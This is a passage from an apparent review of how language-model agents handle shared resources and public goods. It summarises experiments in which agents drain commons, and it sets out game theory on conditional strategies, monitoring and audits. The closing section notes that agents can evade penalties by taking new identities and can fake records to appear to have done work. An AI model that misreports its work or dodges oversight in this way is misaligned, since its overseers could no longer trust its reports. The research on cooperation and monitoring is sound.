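All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover the 11 kWh and overused it otherwise. At the lowest setting, the agents requested about 11 kWh a round on average over the first twelve rounds, roughly as if energy were still plentiful. The reserve was almost completely depleted in 29 of 30 runs. The agents had to take energy from the grid, more than 93 per cent of it in the last twelve of the 24 rounds.

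The researchers call this self-defeating because the same agents that emptied the reserve later needed it. They also call it a coordination failure because the agents' separate choices caused harm they could have avoided under the same rules. With the reserve half full and in good condition, the group was only 1.83 kWh short each round. Each agent could have covered its part by saving less than half a kWh, or under 5 per cent of its nightly demand.

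To check whether self-interest alone explained the outcome, the researchers calculated what agents would do if each maximised its own supply over time. Self-interested agents preserved the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95, but with 0.90 they drained it about as badly as the language models did. The models behaved like self-interested agents that give little weight to the future. The comparison is approximate because the calculation covers only fixed rules for sharing and requesting energy and assumes that the game never ends.

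Asking the models to reason for longer helped only Gemini. At the lowest regrowth setting, its average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46 to 10 per cent, while GPT and Grok did not improve. In the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, most reasoning models were more inclined to free-ride.

### Requests for a fixed capacity

Some resources renew fully every round, regardless of past use. In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit from a system that can supply only one or two. The agents can't communicate, but they know the capacity and group size, and they see how many requests the group made over the last five to ten rounds.

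With four agents and two units, groups of larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to make a request, three or more would have made one in 31.25 per cent of rounds.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak, because their runs also differed in the personalities assigned in the prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. Personality alone made a big difference. In groups of three with one unit, the larger models overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds when the prompt described them as cautious and in 89 per cent when it described them as optimists. The optimists overloaded the system mainly because each of them made requests in nearly every round. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads partly to agents reasoning alike and making requests at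 the same time, but the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated in the groups with a single personality.

The scoring rule also encourages overload. An agent gains a point if it makes a request and the system copes, or if it stays out and the system overloads; otherwise it loses a point. Suppose three of the four agents each request one of the two units. If one of them withdraws, the overload ends, but that agent still loses a point, because staying out earns a point only during an overload. If all four agents request a unit with the same probability, that probability must be about 65 per cent for none of them to be able to gain by changing its own behaviour. The system then overloads in 57 per cent of rounds. The agents' instructions were to maximise their points, so comparing them with coin-tossing measures how safely they behave, not how well they play. The smaller models came close to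 what self-interested players would do.

The experiment leaves out much of what matters in a real shared service. No backlog carries over between rounds, all agents need the resource equally urgently, and groups have at most four members.

### Misjudgment, distrust or greed

A group can drain a resource because its agents misjudge how their use will affect the stock, in which case they need a better forecast. Agents that judge this correctly may still overuse the resource. If they expect the others to take whatever they leave, they need assurance that the others will hold back. If they prefer their own gain even when the others hold back, they need different incentives.

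GovSim provides the best evidence of misjudgment. Piatti and colleagues tested the models separately on the skills that the simulation requires. In one test, a model had to calculate the sustainable catch, assuming that everyone takes the same amount. Distrust and greed play no part here, because the others' behaviour is given and the model has nothing to gain. Differences in accuracy on this test accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived, but models that are better at this calculation tend to be better at other things too. Accuracy on another test, in which the model had to predict the others' catches itself, accounted for slightly more of the variation, at 82 per cent.

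The effect of the universalization sentence also suggests misjudgment. Several models stopped draining the lake when they received it, even though they had just as much to gain from overfishing, so greed alone can't explain their earlier collapses. But the sentence may also have reduced distrust, because mentioning what "everyone" takes implies a common limit.

Curvo and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. They rewrote the fishery as a shared house where rubbish piles up and agents have to spend time and money removing it. The mathematics stayed the same, but nearly every model succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini and both Llama 3 models. Some groups discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. The researchers suggest the models may be more averse to losses than attracted by gains, or may have picked up habits of sharing chores from their training text. Either way,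 agents with the same ability to calculate can cooperate in one version of a problem and fail in another.

Removing discussion doesn't show whether agents take too much because they misjudge the limit or because they distrust each other, since they use discussion both to work out a limit and to reassure each other. After its 20-ton catch, the GPT-4o-mini agent in the mixed group said it had hoped to get ahead, then offered to take 10 tons if everyone else did. The remark suggests greed and the offer suggests distrust, but an agent's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of the cause.

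Assigning relationships to agents didn't separate distrust from ill will in GPT-4.1's three-agent groups. One version specified whether agents believed the others' statements and another whether they liked them, but the gap between all-positive and all-negative relationships was 81 points in both. The energy experiment can't separate the causes either, as its researchers acknowledge. Agents in Mori and Johnson's game have no stock to misjudge, but they may request a unit either because they are greedy or because they expect the others to stay out.

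A clearer test would put the same model in three situations. In the first, it would manage the lake alone, as Perolat and colleagues' learner did with its apples, and a collapse would show misjudgment. In the second, it would fish with four programmed partners that always cut their catches enough to protect the stock, so the model would gain by taking more than its share. If it did so after managing the lake well alone, the cause would be greed. In the third, it would fish with copies of itself. If it overfished with them but took only its share with the programmed partners, the likely cause would be distrust.

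## Conditional strategies in groups larger than two

A *conditional strategy* makes an agent's cooperation depend on what others did before. The best-known one, tit for tat, is for two players. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In a public goods game with two agents and k = 1.5, an agent that keeps its unit gains 0.25 in that round, then loses 0.75 when its partner withholds a unit in reply. The loss is three times the gain and falls only on the agent that defected.

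In a group larger than two, an agent that retaliates by withholding its contribution harms cooperators as well as the defector. With four agents and k = 2, a defector gains half a unit. If another agent withholds its unit in response, the defector loses half a unit, but so does each of the two remaining cooperators. In a group of 64, only one sixty-third of the harm reaches the defector. Agents that see only the total contributed also can't tell the retaliator from a second free-rider, so they may retaliate in turn. People manage better when they also deal with a defector separately. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), members of groups averaging 39 people withheld cooperation from low-contributing neighbours in a side game, and low contributors gave more once both neighbours had done so.

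### Threshold rules and grim trigger

Tit for tat extends to groups of n agents as a threshold rule, where an agent contributes if at least m others did in the last round. With m = 0, the agent always contributes. With m = n − 1, it withholds if even one other agent withheld in the last round. For two agents, this strictest rule is tit for tat, and one lapse leaves the pair taking turns at defecting. In a group of three or more, one lapse ends cooperation altogether. Everyone except the agent that lapsed withholds in the next round, and in the round after that nobody sees enough contributors to continue.

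*Grim trigger* makes the threat explicit: contribute until anyone defects, then never again. Suppose all n agents follow it. Each earns k per round while cooperation lasts. An agent that defects gains 1 − k/n once, and from the next round on it earns 1 instead of k. Weighted by the discount factor δ, those later losses add up to δ(k − 1)/(1 − δ). Defecting does not pay if

δ(k − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − k/n

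and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (n − k) / (k(n − 1)) = q*

The critical ratio is also the minimum patience that grim trigger requires. The threat to stop contributing is credible because an agent only loses by contributing after the others have stopped.

Group size has little effect on the required δ. With k = 2, it is 0.33 for four agents, 0.49 for 64 and 0.50 for 256, and it never exceeds 1/k. If k grows along with the group, the required δ falls. Three other conditions matter more: every agent must see whether anyone defected, no agent may ever fail by accident, and no agent may know which round is the last. If agents know the last round, they have nothing to lose by defecting in it. If they all expect this, they have nothing to lose in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round.

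### What accidents do

Suppose an agent that means to contribute fails 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because a request times out. Under grim trigger, cooperation reaches the next round only if all n agents succeed, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability multiplies the discount factor, so the condition becomes δ × 0.99ⁿ ≥ q*. For k = 2:

| Agents | Rounds in which all act as intended | Average round of the first accident | δ needed without accidents | δ needed with accidents |
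|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 25 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 53% | 2 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 8% | 1 | 0.50 | none is high enough |

Patient agents in the group of 64 would still have reason to start cooperating, but they would usually stop within a few rounds.

Forgiving some failures makes accidental collapse rarer but weakens the deterrent against deliberate defection. If the 64 agents continue cooperating unless more than five contributions are missing in a round, accidents alone end cooperation only about once in 22,000 rounds. But a deliberate defector then causes collapse only when exactly five of the other 63 agents fail in the same round, which happens about once in 2,500 rounds. In all other rounds, its defection does not affect what the others do next, and it keeps 0.97 of a unit each time. Even the threat of permanent collapse deters it only if its discount factor is above 0.9996.

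How demanding that is depends on the length of a round. If agents fish once a month, 2,500 rounds take about two centuries. If programs send requests once a minute, 2,500 rounds take less than two days, and a program that serves its user for months might well have reason not to defect. But the same 64 agents would have to stay together for that long, and constant defectors soon use up the tolerance for accidental defections. Once one agent defects in every round, a second agent's defection is decisive in about one round in 320. With five constant defectors, any accidental defection among the other 59 agents ends cooperation, and at least one occurs in 45 per cent of rounds.

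Agents with longer memories can distinguish accidental defections from habitual ones. Over 100 rounds, a group of 64 agents that all try to cooperate misses about 64 contributions, whereas a group of the same size with one constant defector misses about 163. An agent that defects only occasionally would still be hard to detect, a problem that the theory of noisy signals addresses. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) describes all the cooperative strategies that no other strategy can invade when agents may remember any number of past rounds. It finds that cooperation is still harder to evolve in larger groups.

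### Why reciprocity has trouble getting started

A strategy may be stable once everyone uses it but never spread. Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups*, studied whether threshold rules could evolve in a population whose members meet in random groups, play repeatedly and reproduce according to their earnings. They concluded that the conditions for this become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

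A simplified case shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a fraction x of a large population uses the strictest rule and the rest always defect. An agent using the strict rule loses 1 − k/n in the first round compared with a defector. It recovers this loss only if all n − 1 of its partners use the rule too, which has probability xⁿ⁻¹. If groups stay together for L rounds on average, the rule earns more than constant defection when

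xⁿ⁻¹ (k − 1)(L − 1) > 1 − k/n

With k = 2 and 25 rounds, in groups of four, reciprocators must already make up 28 per cent of the population. The share rises to 95 per cent in groups of 64 and 99 per cent in groups of 256. Below these shares, defectors earn more and reciprocators die out.

Reciprocators with lower thresholds can cooperate in groups that contain some defectors, so they can establish themselves more easily. But each of those defectors earns one unit more per round than the reciprocators in its group, so the reciprocators can't take over the population. The threshold also can't be arbitrarily low, because with k = 2, when fewer than half of the group contributes, contributors earn less than they would if everyone defected.

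According to *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), models at the time allowed stable altruistic cooperation among unrelated individuals only in small groups. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, allowed group members to be related. Modest relatedness is enough for a rule to invade if it requires only a small fraction of the group to have cooperated. Rules that require nearly everyone to have cooperated deter defection best, but they can invade only if relatedness is high. Relatedness helps because it makes reciprocators more likely to meet one another while they are still rare, but it does not address accidental defections.

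### All-or-none

Threshold rules are only a few of the ways an agent can respond to the previous round. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) modelled competition among all strategies that specify whether to contribute in the first round and after each possible number of contributions, from none to n. There are 2ⁿ⁺² such strategies, or 128 for groups of five and 4,096 for groups of ten. A population of 100 agents met in random groups, and agents tended to copy those that earned more, while new strategies occasionally appeared. After each round, the group played another with probability 0.96, so games lasted 25 rounds on average. Agents did the opposite of what their strategy prescribed in 5 per cent of decisions.

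The most successful strategy was called *all-or-none*, in which an agent contributes if everyone or no one contributed last round, and otherwise withholds. No threshold rule can do this, because a threshold low enough to allow contributing after complete defection would allow it after every other outcome too. All-or-none recovers quickly from accidents. If one agent fails to contribute, everyone withholds in the next round, and because that round is unanimous, everyone contributes in the one after. With two players, all-or-none is the same as win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last action if that action did well and changes it if it did badly.

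Quick forgiveness also makes for a weak threat. A defector loses k − 1 for one round rather than for ever, so even without accidents the condition is

δ(k − 1) ≥ 1 − k/n

With four agents and k = 2, δ must be at least 0.5, compared with 0.33 for grim trigger. In the traditional laboratory game with four players and k = 1.6, the loss and the gain are both 0.6, so no discount factor below 1 is enough, whereas grim trigger would need only 0.5.

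Pinheiro and colleagues' main simulations used conditions much more favorable to cooperation. They set the per-head return at 0.85, so an agent lost only 0.15 of its unit by contributing. In a group of five, each agent earned 4.25 if everyone contributed and 1 if no one did. The groups also had at most ten members. All-or-none dominated at every group size tested and across a wide range of error rates. When errors were more frequent, the surviving strategies treated nearly unanimous rounds as unanimous. In separate runs with groups of five and no errors, cooperation stayed high for multiplication factors of 2, 3 and 4, provided games lasted long enough.

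All-or-none works less well with hundreds of agents. If everyone plays it, the group tries to cooperate only after a round without accidents. At an error rate of 1 per cent, few rounds are accident-free once the group has 256 members. Even with 64 agents and k = 2, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. A defector loses one unit when punished, but in 47 per cent of rounds another agent's accident would have triggered the punishment anyway. Defecting therefore gains 0.97 units and adds an expected loss of about 0.53.

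Like the strict threshold rule, all-or-none needs enough users before it can spread against constant defectors, although a higher multiplication factor lowers the number. When accidents occur, agents that always contribute can gradually replace threshold reciprocators, because the two behave almost alike, and this leaves the population open to defectors. Unlike threshold reciprocators, all-or-none players resist this replacement by exploiting unconditional contributors. After an accident, they withhold while the unconditional agent keeps contributing, so no round is unanimous and they continue to withhold.

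That would be a serious flaw in a group whose agents have different principals, because one assistant instructed to contribute every time could prevent all the others from resuming cooperation until it accidentally failed to contribute.

### What one agent can enforce

Both threshold rules and all-or-none work only if many agents adopt them. *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2014) studies how much a single agent can achieve, and extends *zero-determinant* strategies from two-player games to larger groups. Such a strategy forces a linear relationship between the agent's own long-run payoff and the payoffs of the others, whatever the others do. In the two-player game, tit for tat, always cooperating and always defecting all have this property (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015, *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer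 games*).

Tit for tat can be extended to a group by having an agent contribute with a probability equal to the fraction of the other members that contributed last round. In the long run, the agent therefore contributes exactly as often as the others do on average. Since all members receive the same share of the pool, it also earns what the others earn on average. If it contributed only 80 per cent as often as they did, it would always earn more than their average, which game theorists call extortion. A generous version would earn less than the others to keep cooperation going.

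So any agent can make sure that it doesn't fall behind the average, but this does not ensure that the others cooperate. In a pair with k = 1.5, a contribution costs 0.25 and brings back 0.75 from a tit-for-tat partner in the next round. In a group of four with k = 2, it costs 0.5 and raises a proportional player's chance of contributing by 1/3, which is worth 0.17. With 64 agents, the cost is 0.97 and the return is 0.0005. If everyone else defects, the proportional player soon defects too, and all earn the same low payoff. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* likewise finds that one player has much less power to fix or extort the others' payoffs than in a two-player game, and that this power shrinks as more players join or the multiplication factor rises.

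If every agent is proportional, their small responses add up, and cooperation is worthwhile for δ above 0.6 with four agents and above 0.984 with 64. Accidents also reduce contributions gradually, because no single failure can cause a collapse. When 1 per cent of intended contributions fail, the average contribution falls by 1 per cent a round and takes 69 rounds to halve, whether there are four agents or 256. A little generosity can offset the decline, but it also reduces what an agent loses by defecting.

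One agent can have more influence if the others respond to it without calculating their own advantage. In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024) simulated three conditional cooperators and trained a fourth agent to increase their contributions through its own. The conditional cooperators, modelled on people's behaviour in experiments, repeat what brought them an acceptable payoff and tend to give more after rounds in which others gave more. Over games of 25 rounds with k = 1.6, total contributions were 8 to 9 per cent higher than with four conditional cooperators. The trained agent received no reward for its own earnings, so a principal who deployed it would have to accept any loss of earnings from its contributions.

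### Do language-model agents respond to one another?

These strategies matter for language-model agents only if the agents' contributions depend on what others did. A record of steady cooperation can't establish this, because a grim-trigger player, a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional contributor all behave identically when everyone contributes in every round.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to identify language models' strategies from their moves. They simulated games between players using four known strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. They then trained a neural network to recognise each strategy when 5 per cent of moves were errors, and it was about 94 per cent accurate. They applied the network to language models that had played the two-player prisoner's dilemma for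 ten rounds, and kept only classifications made with more than 90 per cent confidence.

Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was unconditional cooperation, at 31.7 per cent. Mistral Large had a fairly even mix, with tit for tat slightly ahead at 29.9 per cent. These figures suggest that conditional play is common, but the evidence is weak because the researchers counted each sequence of moves under every strategy it fitted. A model that cooperated throughout could therefore add to the totals for conditional strategies. Some of the researchers' statements also conflict. They conclude that Llama often defects unconditionally, although its most common label was win-stay, lose-shift. They associate Vietnamese prompts with more defection in one place and with the most unconditional cooperation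 in another.

The same researchers also ran a public goods game with three agents, but they didn't classify strategies in it. Each agent could contribute 10 units or keep them, and the multiplication factor was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Agents saw the full history in their prompt and were usually told that there would be ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large contributed more often when the factor was higher. Contribution rates started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and then fell, and most groups had converged on keeping their units by the last rounds. Agents prompted to have a "selfish" personality contributed at most 2 per cent of the time.

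The decline could equally mean that agents stopped contributing because others had stopped or that they anticipated a known last round, in which a self-interested player keeps its unit regardless of the history. Ten moves per agent are also very few for telling strategies apart in a group. Pinheiro and colleagues count 32 possible strategies for each player in a group of three, even when players look back only one round.

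A better test controls what the partners do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this in a collective-risk game. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. The group as a whole does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and by contributing exactly 120 units when p is above it.

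The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. In some of them, six copies of one model played together. In others, one model played with five scripted partners without knowing that they were scripted. These are the average totals that an agent contributed:

| Model | With partners that always give 0 | With copies of itself | With partners that always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 15.3 |
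| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

The middle column averages games at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and the outer columns average five levels of risk from 0.1 to 0.9.

Risk had little effect on how much most of the models contributed. When playing with copies of themselves, all except Grok gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk, p, was zero and there was nothing to protect. The type of partner mattered much more. In games with partners that gave a fixed amount, it explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 per cent.

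But no model played tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player would give almost nothing in the left column, 20 in the middle and close to 40 on the right. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less to generous partners than to their own copies, and Qwen gave most to partners that gave nothing.

A simpler explanation for Gemini's behaviour is that it gave about 2 units a round until the outcome was settled. An agent doing this would contribute 12 units with either type of scripted partner, because after six rounds the target is out of reach in one case and already met in the other. Gemini's totals of 13.8 and 10.9 are close to that. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna gave considerably less when their partners contributed nothing, which may be retaliation or may mean they gave up on the target early. Qwen and Grok kept giving large amounts after the outcome was settled. The prompt listed past contributions but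 not the running total, so poor arithmetic may account for some of this.

The instructions also affected the results. The basic prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and didn't tell agents what to maximise. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk fell from about 20 units to less than 2. With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its contributions to the level of risk, giving 7.7 units at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9. They used the instruction only in games between copies of the same model, so they didn't test whether it would change how agents respond to their partners. They also tested one model per provider and ran ten games per condition.

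Games that mix two models show how groups of near-fixed contributors can fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but with nothing to spare, because each agent gave exactly 2 units in almost every round. Qwen usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Any of the other five could have covered the missing 2 units by giving 4 in a single round, but the shortfall came in the last round, when it was too late to respond. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than the minimum and could still reach the target with one Qwen agent among them.

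## Monitoring, and how much of it a large group needs

An agent with a conditional strategy can respond only to what it learns about the others. *Monitoring* is any way a group learns, exactly or with error, what its members did. GovSim's agents saw one another's catches, while agents in the energy experiment saw only the state of the reserve. A group can also check a few members at random in a round and learn nothing about the rest in that round.

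### Totals, individual records and random samples

Suppose that agents who mean to contribute fail 10 per cent of the time, each independently, and that one agent never contributes. A group that sees only total contributions has to detect this defector against the accidental failures. With 64 agents, the number of accidental failures has a standard deviation of 2.4 per round, while the defector adds only 0.9 missed contributions on average. Adding up rounds helps because the defector's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random variation grows only with its square root. The shortfall reaches three standard deviations after about as many rounds as the group has members, so 64 agents need about 64 rounds and 6,400 agents need about 6,400. Even then, the group can't tell from the total who is defecting.

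With a record of each agent's acts, the group can identify the defector much sooner, even though the record also includes accidental misses. The group could treat any agent that misses several contributions in a row as a defector. In a group of 64, the chance that any honest agent misses five given rounds in a row is below one in a thousand. A group of 6,400, a hundred times as large, needs only two more rounds, seven in all, to keep the chance equally low.

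If the group checks each agent in a random tenth of the rounds, it needs about ten times as many rounds to gather the same evidence. The number of agents still has little effect on how many rounds it needs.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The general result on cooperation in repeated games is the *folk theorem*. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, state informally that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could hold that player to. Full cooperation in a public goods game is one such outcome, but so are many worse ones. Versions of the theorem exist for almost every kind of imperfect monitoring.

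The theorem concerns whether, in a fixed game with a given number of agents and given monitoring, some discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation. Such a discount factor can exist for both 4 agents and 4,000, even if the larger group needs far more patience. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) therefore lets group size, patience and monitoring vary together.

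The amount of information that cooperation requires at a given level of patience grows in proportion to the group's size if each agent sometimes fails to cooperate by accident. These results depend on such accidents, because without them grim trigger needs only a yes-or-no signal of whether everyone cooperated, however large the group is.

### Information per agent

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, each round has three steps:

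1. Each agent chooses an act.
2. Chance turns each act into an outcome, independently for each agent. A request may time out, for instance.
3. The group sees a public signal that depends on the outcomes but not on what the agents intended.

They measure the information in the signal by its *channel capacity*, C, the most that seeing the signal can, on average, reduce uncertainty about the outcomes. C can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible signals, so a yes-or-no signal carries at most 1 bit. The number of contributors among 64 agents has 65 possible values and carries at most about 6 bits, while a record of whether each agent contributed can carry up to 64 bits. For 6,400 agents, the limits are about 13 bits and 6,400 bits.

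Since the accidents are independent, the information that the signal carries about the separate agents adds up to at most C, or C/n per agent on average. An agent about whom the signal reveals little can't change the signal much, so its behaviour has little effect on how the others treat it later. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the average amount agents could gain by deviating in a single round is at most

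√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/n)

multiplied by a constant that depends on the error rate and the range of payoffs. When (1 − δ)n/C is large, this limit is close to zero. In the public goods game, every contributor could gain by stopping, so hardly anyone can be contributing. The proof assumes that the range of payoffs doesn't grow with the group, which holds if k is fixed.

The paper's examples of signals whose information grows more slowly than the group include the level of a shared stock and the output of a team. With such a signal, the expected length of the game, 1/(1 − δ) rounds, must grow at least in proportion to the number of agents. But on online marketplaces, each new seller brings a new rating, so C grows with n.

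The theorem describes how requirements grow, but its constant is too loose to show what happens in groups of dozens. With k = 2, δ = 0.95, a yes-or-no signal, and a 10 per cent chance that an act turns into its opposite, the limit rules out universal contribution only in groups of more than about 15,000. Universal contribution may also fail in smaller groups, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that random auditing comes close to the best a group can do with limited information. In each round, every agent's outcome becomes public with probability C/n. Patient agents can then sustain cooperation if (1 − δ)n log n/C goes to zero. If the audit rate per agent is fixed, 1/(1 − δ) only has to grow slightly faster than log n.

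The proof divides the game into blocks of rounds. During each block, an agent gains or loses credit according to audits of its own acts, and the group settles the balance by how it plays in the next block. A long run of bad luck could push one agent's balance beyond what the next block can settle. The group then has to abandon its plan for the rest of the block, which leaves everyone worse off. This is very unlikely for any one agent, but every additional agent adds another chance of it, which is where the factor log n comes from.

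### Why one act stops mattering to a group-wide test

A group could instead punish everyone whenever too few members contribute. Sugaya and Wolitzky study the case where all members' future payoffs rise and fall together, and find that cooperation then requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow exponentially with the size of the group. Better monitoring doesn't help, because even a group that sees every outcome does best by simply punishing everyone if the number of good outcomes falls below a threshold.

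The public goods game with k = 2 shows how fast the requirement grows. Suppose that contributors fail 10 per cent of the time and that the group stops contributing for good once too many contributions are missing in a round. With the most favourable threshold for each group size, deterring defection requires:

| Agents | Lowest sufficient δ | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 2 |
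| 16 | 0.94 | 17 |
| 64 | 0.998 | about 630 |
| 256 | 0.99999996 | about 23 million |

For 64 agents, the best test tolerates 12 missing contributions. An agent's contribution affects whether cooperation continues only if exactly 12 of the other 63 are missing, which happens in 1.2 per cent of rounds. Accidents alone cause a collapse in 1.0 per cent of rounds, and a defection raises this to 2.1 per cent. Under a stricter test that tolerates only six, each agent's contribution would matter in 17 per cent of rounds, but accidents would end cooperation in nearly half of all rounds, so agents would have little future cooperation to lose by defecting.

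In a larger group, one agent's act is even less likely to be decisive at any threshold near the average. As the threshold becomes more lenient, the probability of accidental collapse falls faster than the probability that one agent's act is decisive, so the best test is lenient. But both probabilities are then so small that the threat gives agents a reason to cooperate only if the future is enormously long.

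### An audit example

Auditing avoids this problem because the penalty falls only on the agent that defected. Suppose agents never fail by accident, audits make no errors, and the group permanently excludes anyone it catches from the shared return. An excluded agent keeps its own unit and earns 1 per round instead of k. If the group audits each agent with probability a, a defection gains 1 − k/n immediately and brings an expected later loss of aδ(k − 1)/(1 − δ). Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

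a ≥ (1 − k/n)(1 − δ)/(δ(k − 1))

With k = 2 and δ = 0.95, the audit probability must be at least 2.6 per cent for 4 agents and 5.1 per cent for 64. That is about 0.1 audits per round in the small group and 3.3 in the large one. The required probability never exceeds 5.3 per cent, however large the group, but the number of audits grows with group size.

Accidents raise these figures only a little. If contributors in the group of 64 fail by accident 10 per cent of the time and the group can't tell accidents from defections, it needs about 4 audits per round. The group would also exclude honest agents, each after 160 rounds on average, so a real system would do better with a milder penalty for a first failure. But the group could sustain cooperation at δ = 0.95 by checking 6 per cent of the acts, whereas the group-wide test counted all of them and needed δ = 0.998.

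The example also assumes that the group can exclude someone, which is easy for a service that issues access keys but difficult for a lake that anyone can reach. It leaves out the costs of auditing and of enforcing the penalty.

Exclusion also has to last. If an agent can return under a new name after missing one round, it loses only δ(k − 1), or 0.95. The group of 4 would then have to audit each agent 53 per cent of the time to deter defection, and the group of 64 couldn't deter it even by auditing everyone in every round. If returning takes ten rounds, the group of 64 needs to audit each agent only 13 per cent of the time.

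Pai and colleagues provide a lower limit that applies to every form of reward or punishment. They consider signals for which a change in one agent's act changes the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus γ. Computer scientists call this property differential privacy and use it to protect personal data. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no agent in a stable arrangement can be passing up a gain larger than

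δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

in any round, because the others can't detect its defection reliably enough to make it pay later. If the group sees a random sample of s acts out of n, then ε is 0 and γ is s/n. For the group of 64 with δ = 0.95, this means that fewer than about 1.1 audits per round can't sustain contributions, provided that the agents learn about one another only from the sample. The exclusion scheme's 3.3 is thus within a factor of three of the minimum.

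The same limit applies to noisy totals. If the group announces the share of members that contributed, with random error of a fixed size, the largest gain an agent can pass up shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. Further analysis of the announcement doesn't help, because processing a differentially private signal can't restore information about individuals.

### Populations with some fixed defectors

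So far we have assumed that every agent would cooperate if that were in its interest. But a large population probably includes some agents that always defect, perhaps because of a faulty prompt or a principal who doesn't care about penalties. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) study populations in which each agent has a small, independent chance of always defecting.

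They build on their earlier result for anonymous games, in which an agent's payoff depends on what the others do but not on which of them does it. If defectors always earn more than cooperators in such a game, cooperation disappears as the population grows, however patient the agents are and even if everyone sees every act. Fixed defectors, which defect whatever the others do, would earn more than cooperators, so a self-interested agent would want to imitate them. The others could deter that agent only by reacting to one additional defector. In a population of 10,000 where each agent has a 1 per cent chance of being a fixed defector, there are about 100 of them, give or take 10, so one more is within the normal variation.

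In a group of 64 with the same 1 per cent chance, however, an agent's 63 partners include no fixed defector more than half the time, so an imitator would stand out. The theorem therefore matters little for small groups unless fixed defectors are common.

The 2022 paper extends the result to games in which agents can treat one another individually. The outcome then depends on whether the group can push a defector's payoff below the population average. Suppose members of a public goods game can send money to contributors, and a small part of every payment is lost. An agent that neither contributes nor pays always earns more than the average, because payments only move money between the others. Voluntary rewards therefore can't sustain contributions in a large population with fixed defectors, but fines on non-contributors can. Exclusion also pushes a defector's payoff below the average in the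 audit example, where an excluded agent earns 1 while the members earn 2. Rewards do work if they come from an outside payer who has enough money and is known to be reliable.

Agents that meet in pairs and recognise their partners can punish a known defector with little loss by refusing to help it while still helping everyone else. But help may also benefit third parties, and Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that cooperation in a large population fails once each third party gains more than half the difference between the partner's gain and the helper's loss. If the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 3, the limit is 1. Above that limit, defectors gain so much from the help that others give one another that refusing to help them no longer leaves them worse off than average.

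### Logs, names and unclear acts

One part of monitoring is easier when the agents are software. A service that issues a separate key to each assistant can record which one made each request, so the information it collects grows with the number of assistants. Without this log, the assistants might notice only that the service had slowed down, which reflects their total use. Publishing the log, or letting the provider act on it, would allow the group to monitor individual use as well as the total.

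But a log links actions only to a key, and the person behind it can open several accounts or abandon one after a penalty. As the audit example shows, even perfect monitoring then fails to deter defection in a large group unless new accounts are costly or slow to obtain.

A complete log is also not enough to determine whether an act was a contribution. A burst of requests may come from a greedy assistant or from one with an urgent job. When four firms' agents share the work of checking a software library, an agent that reports no faults may have checked carefully or not at all. Audits are therefore sometimes wrong, and an agent can try to produce records that make it look as if it did the work.

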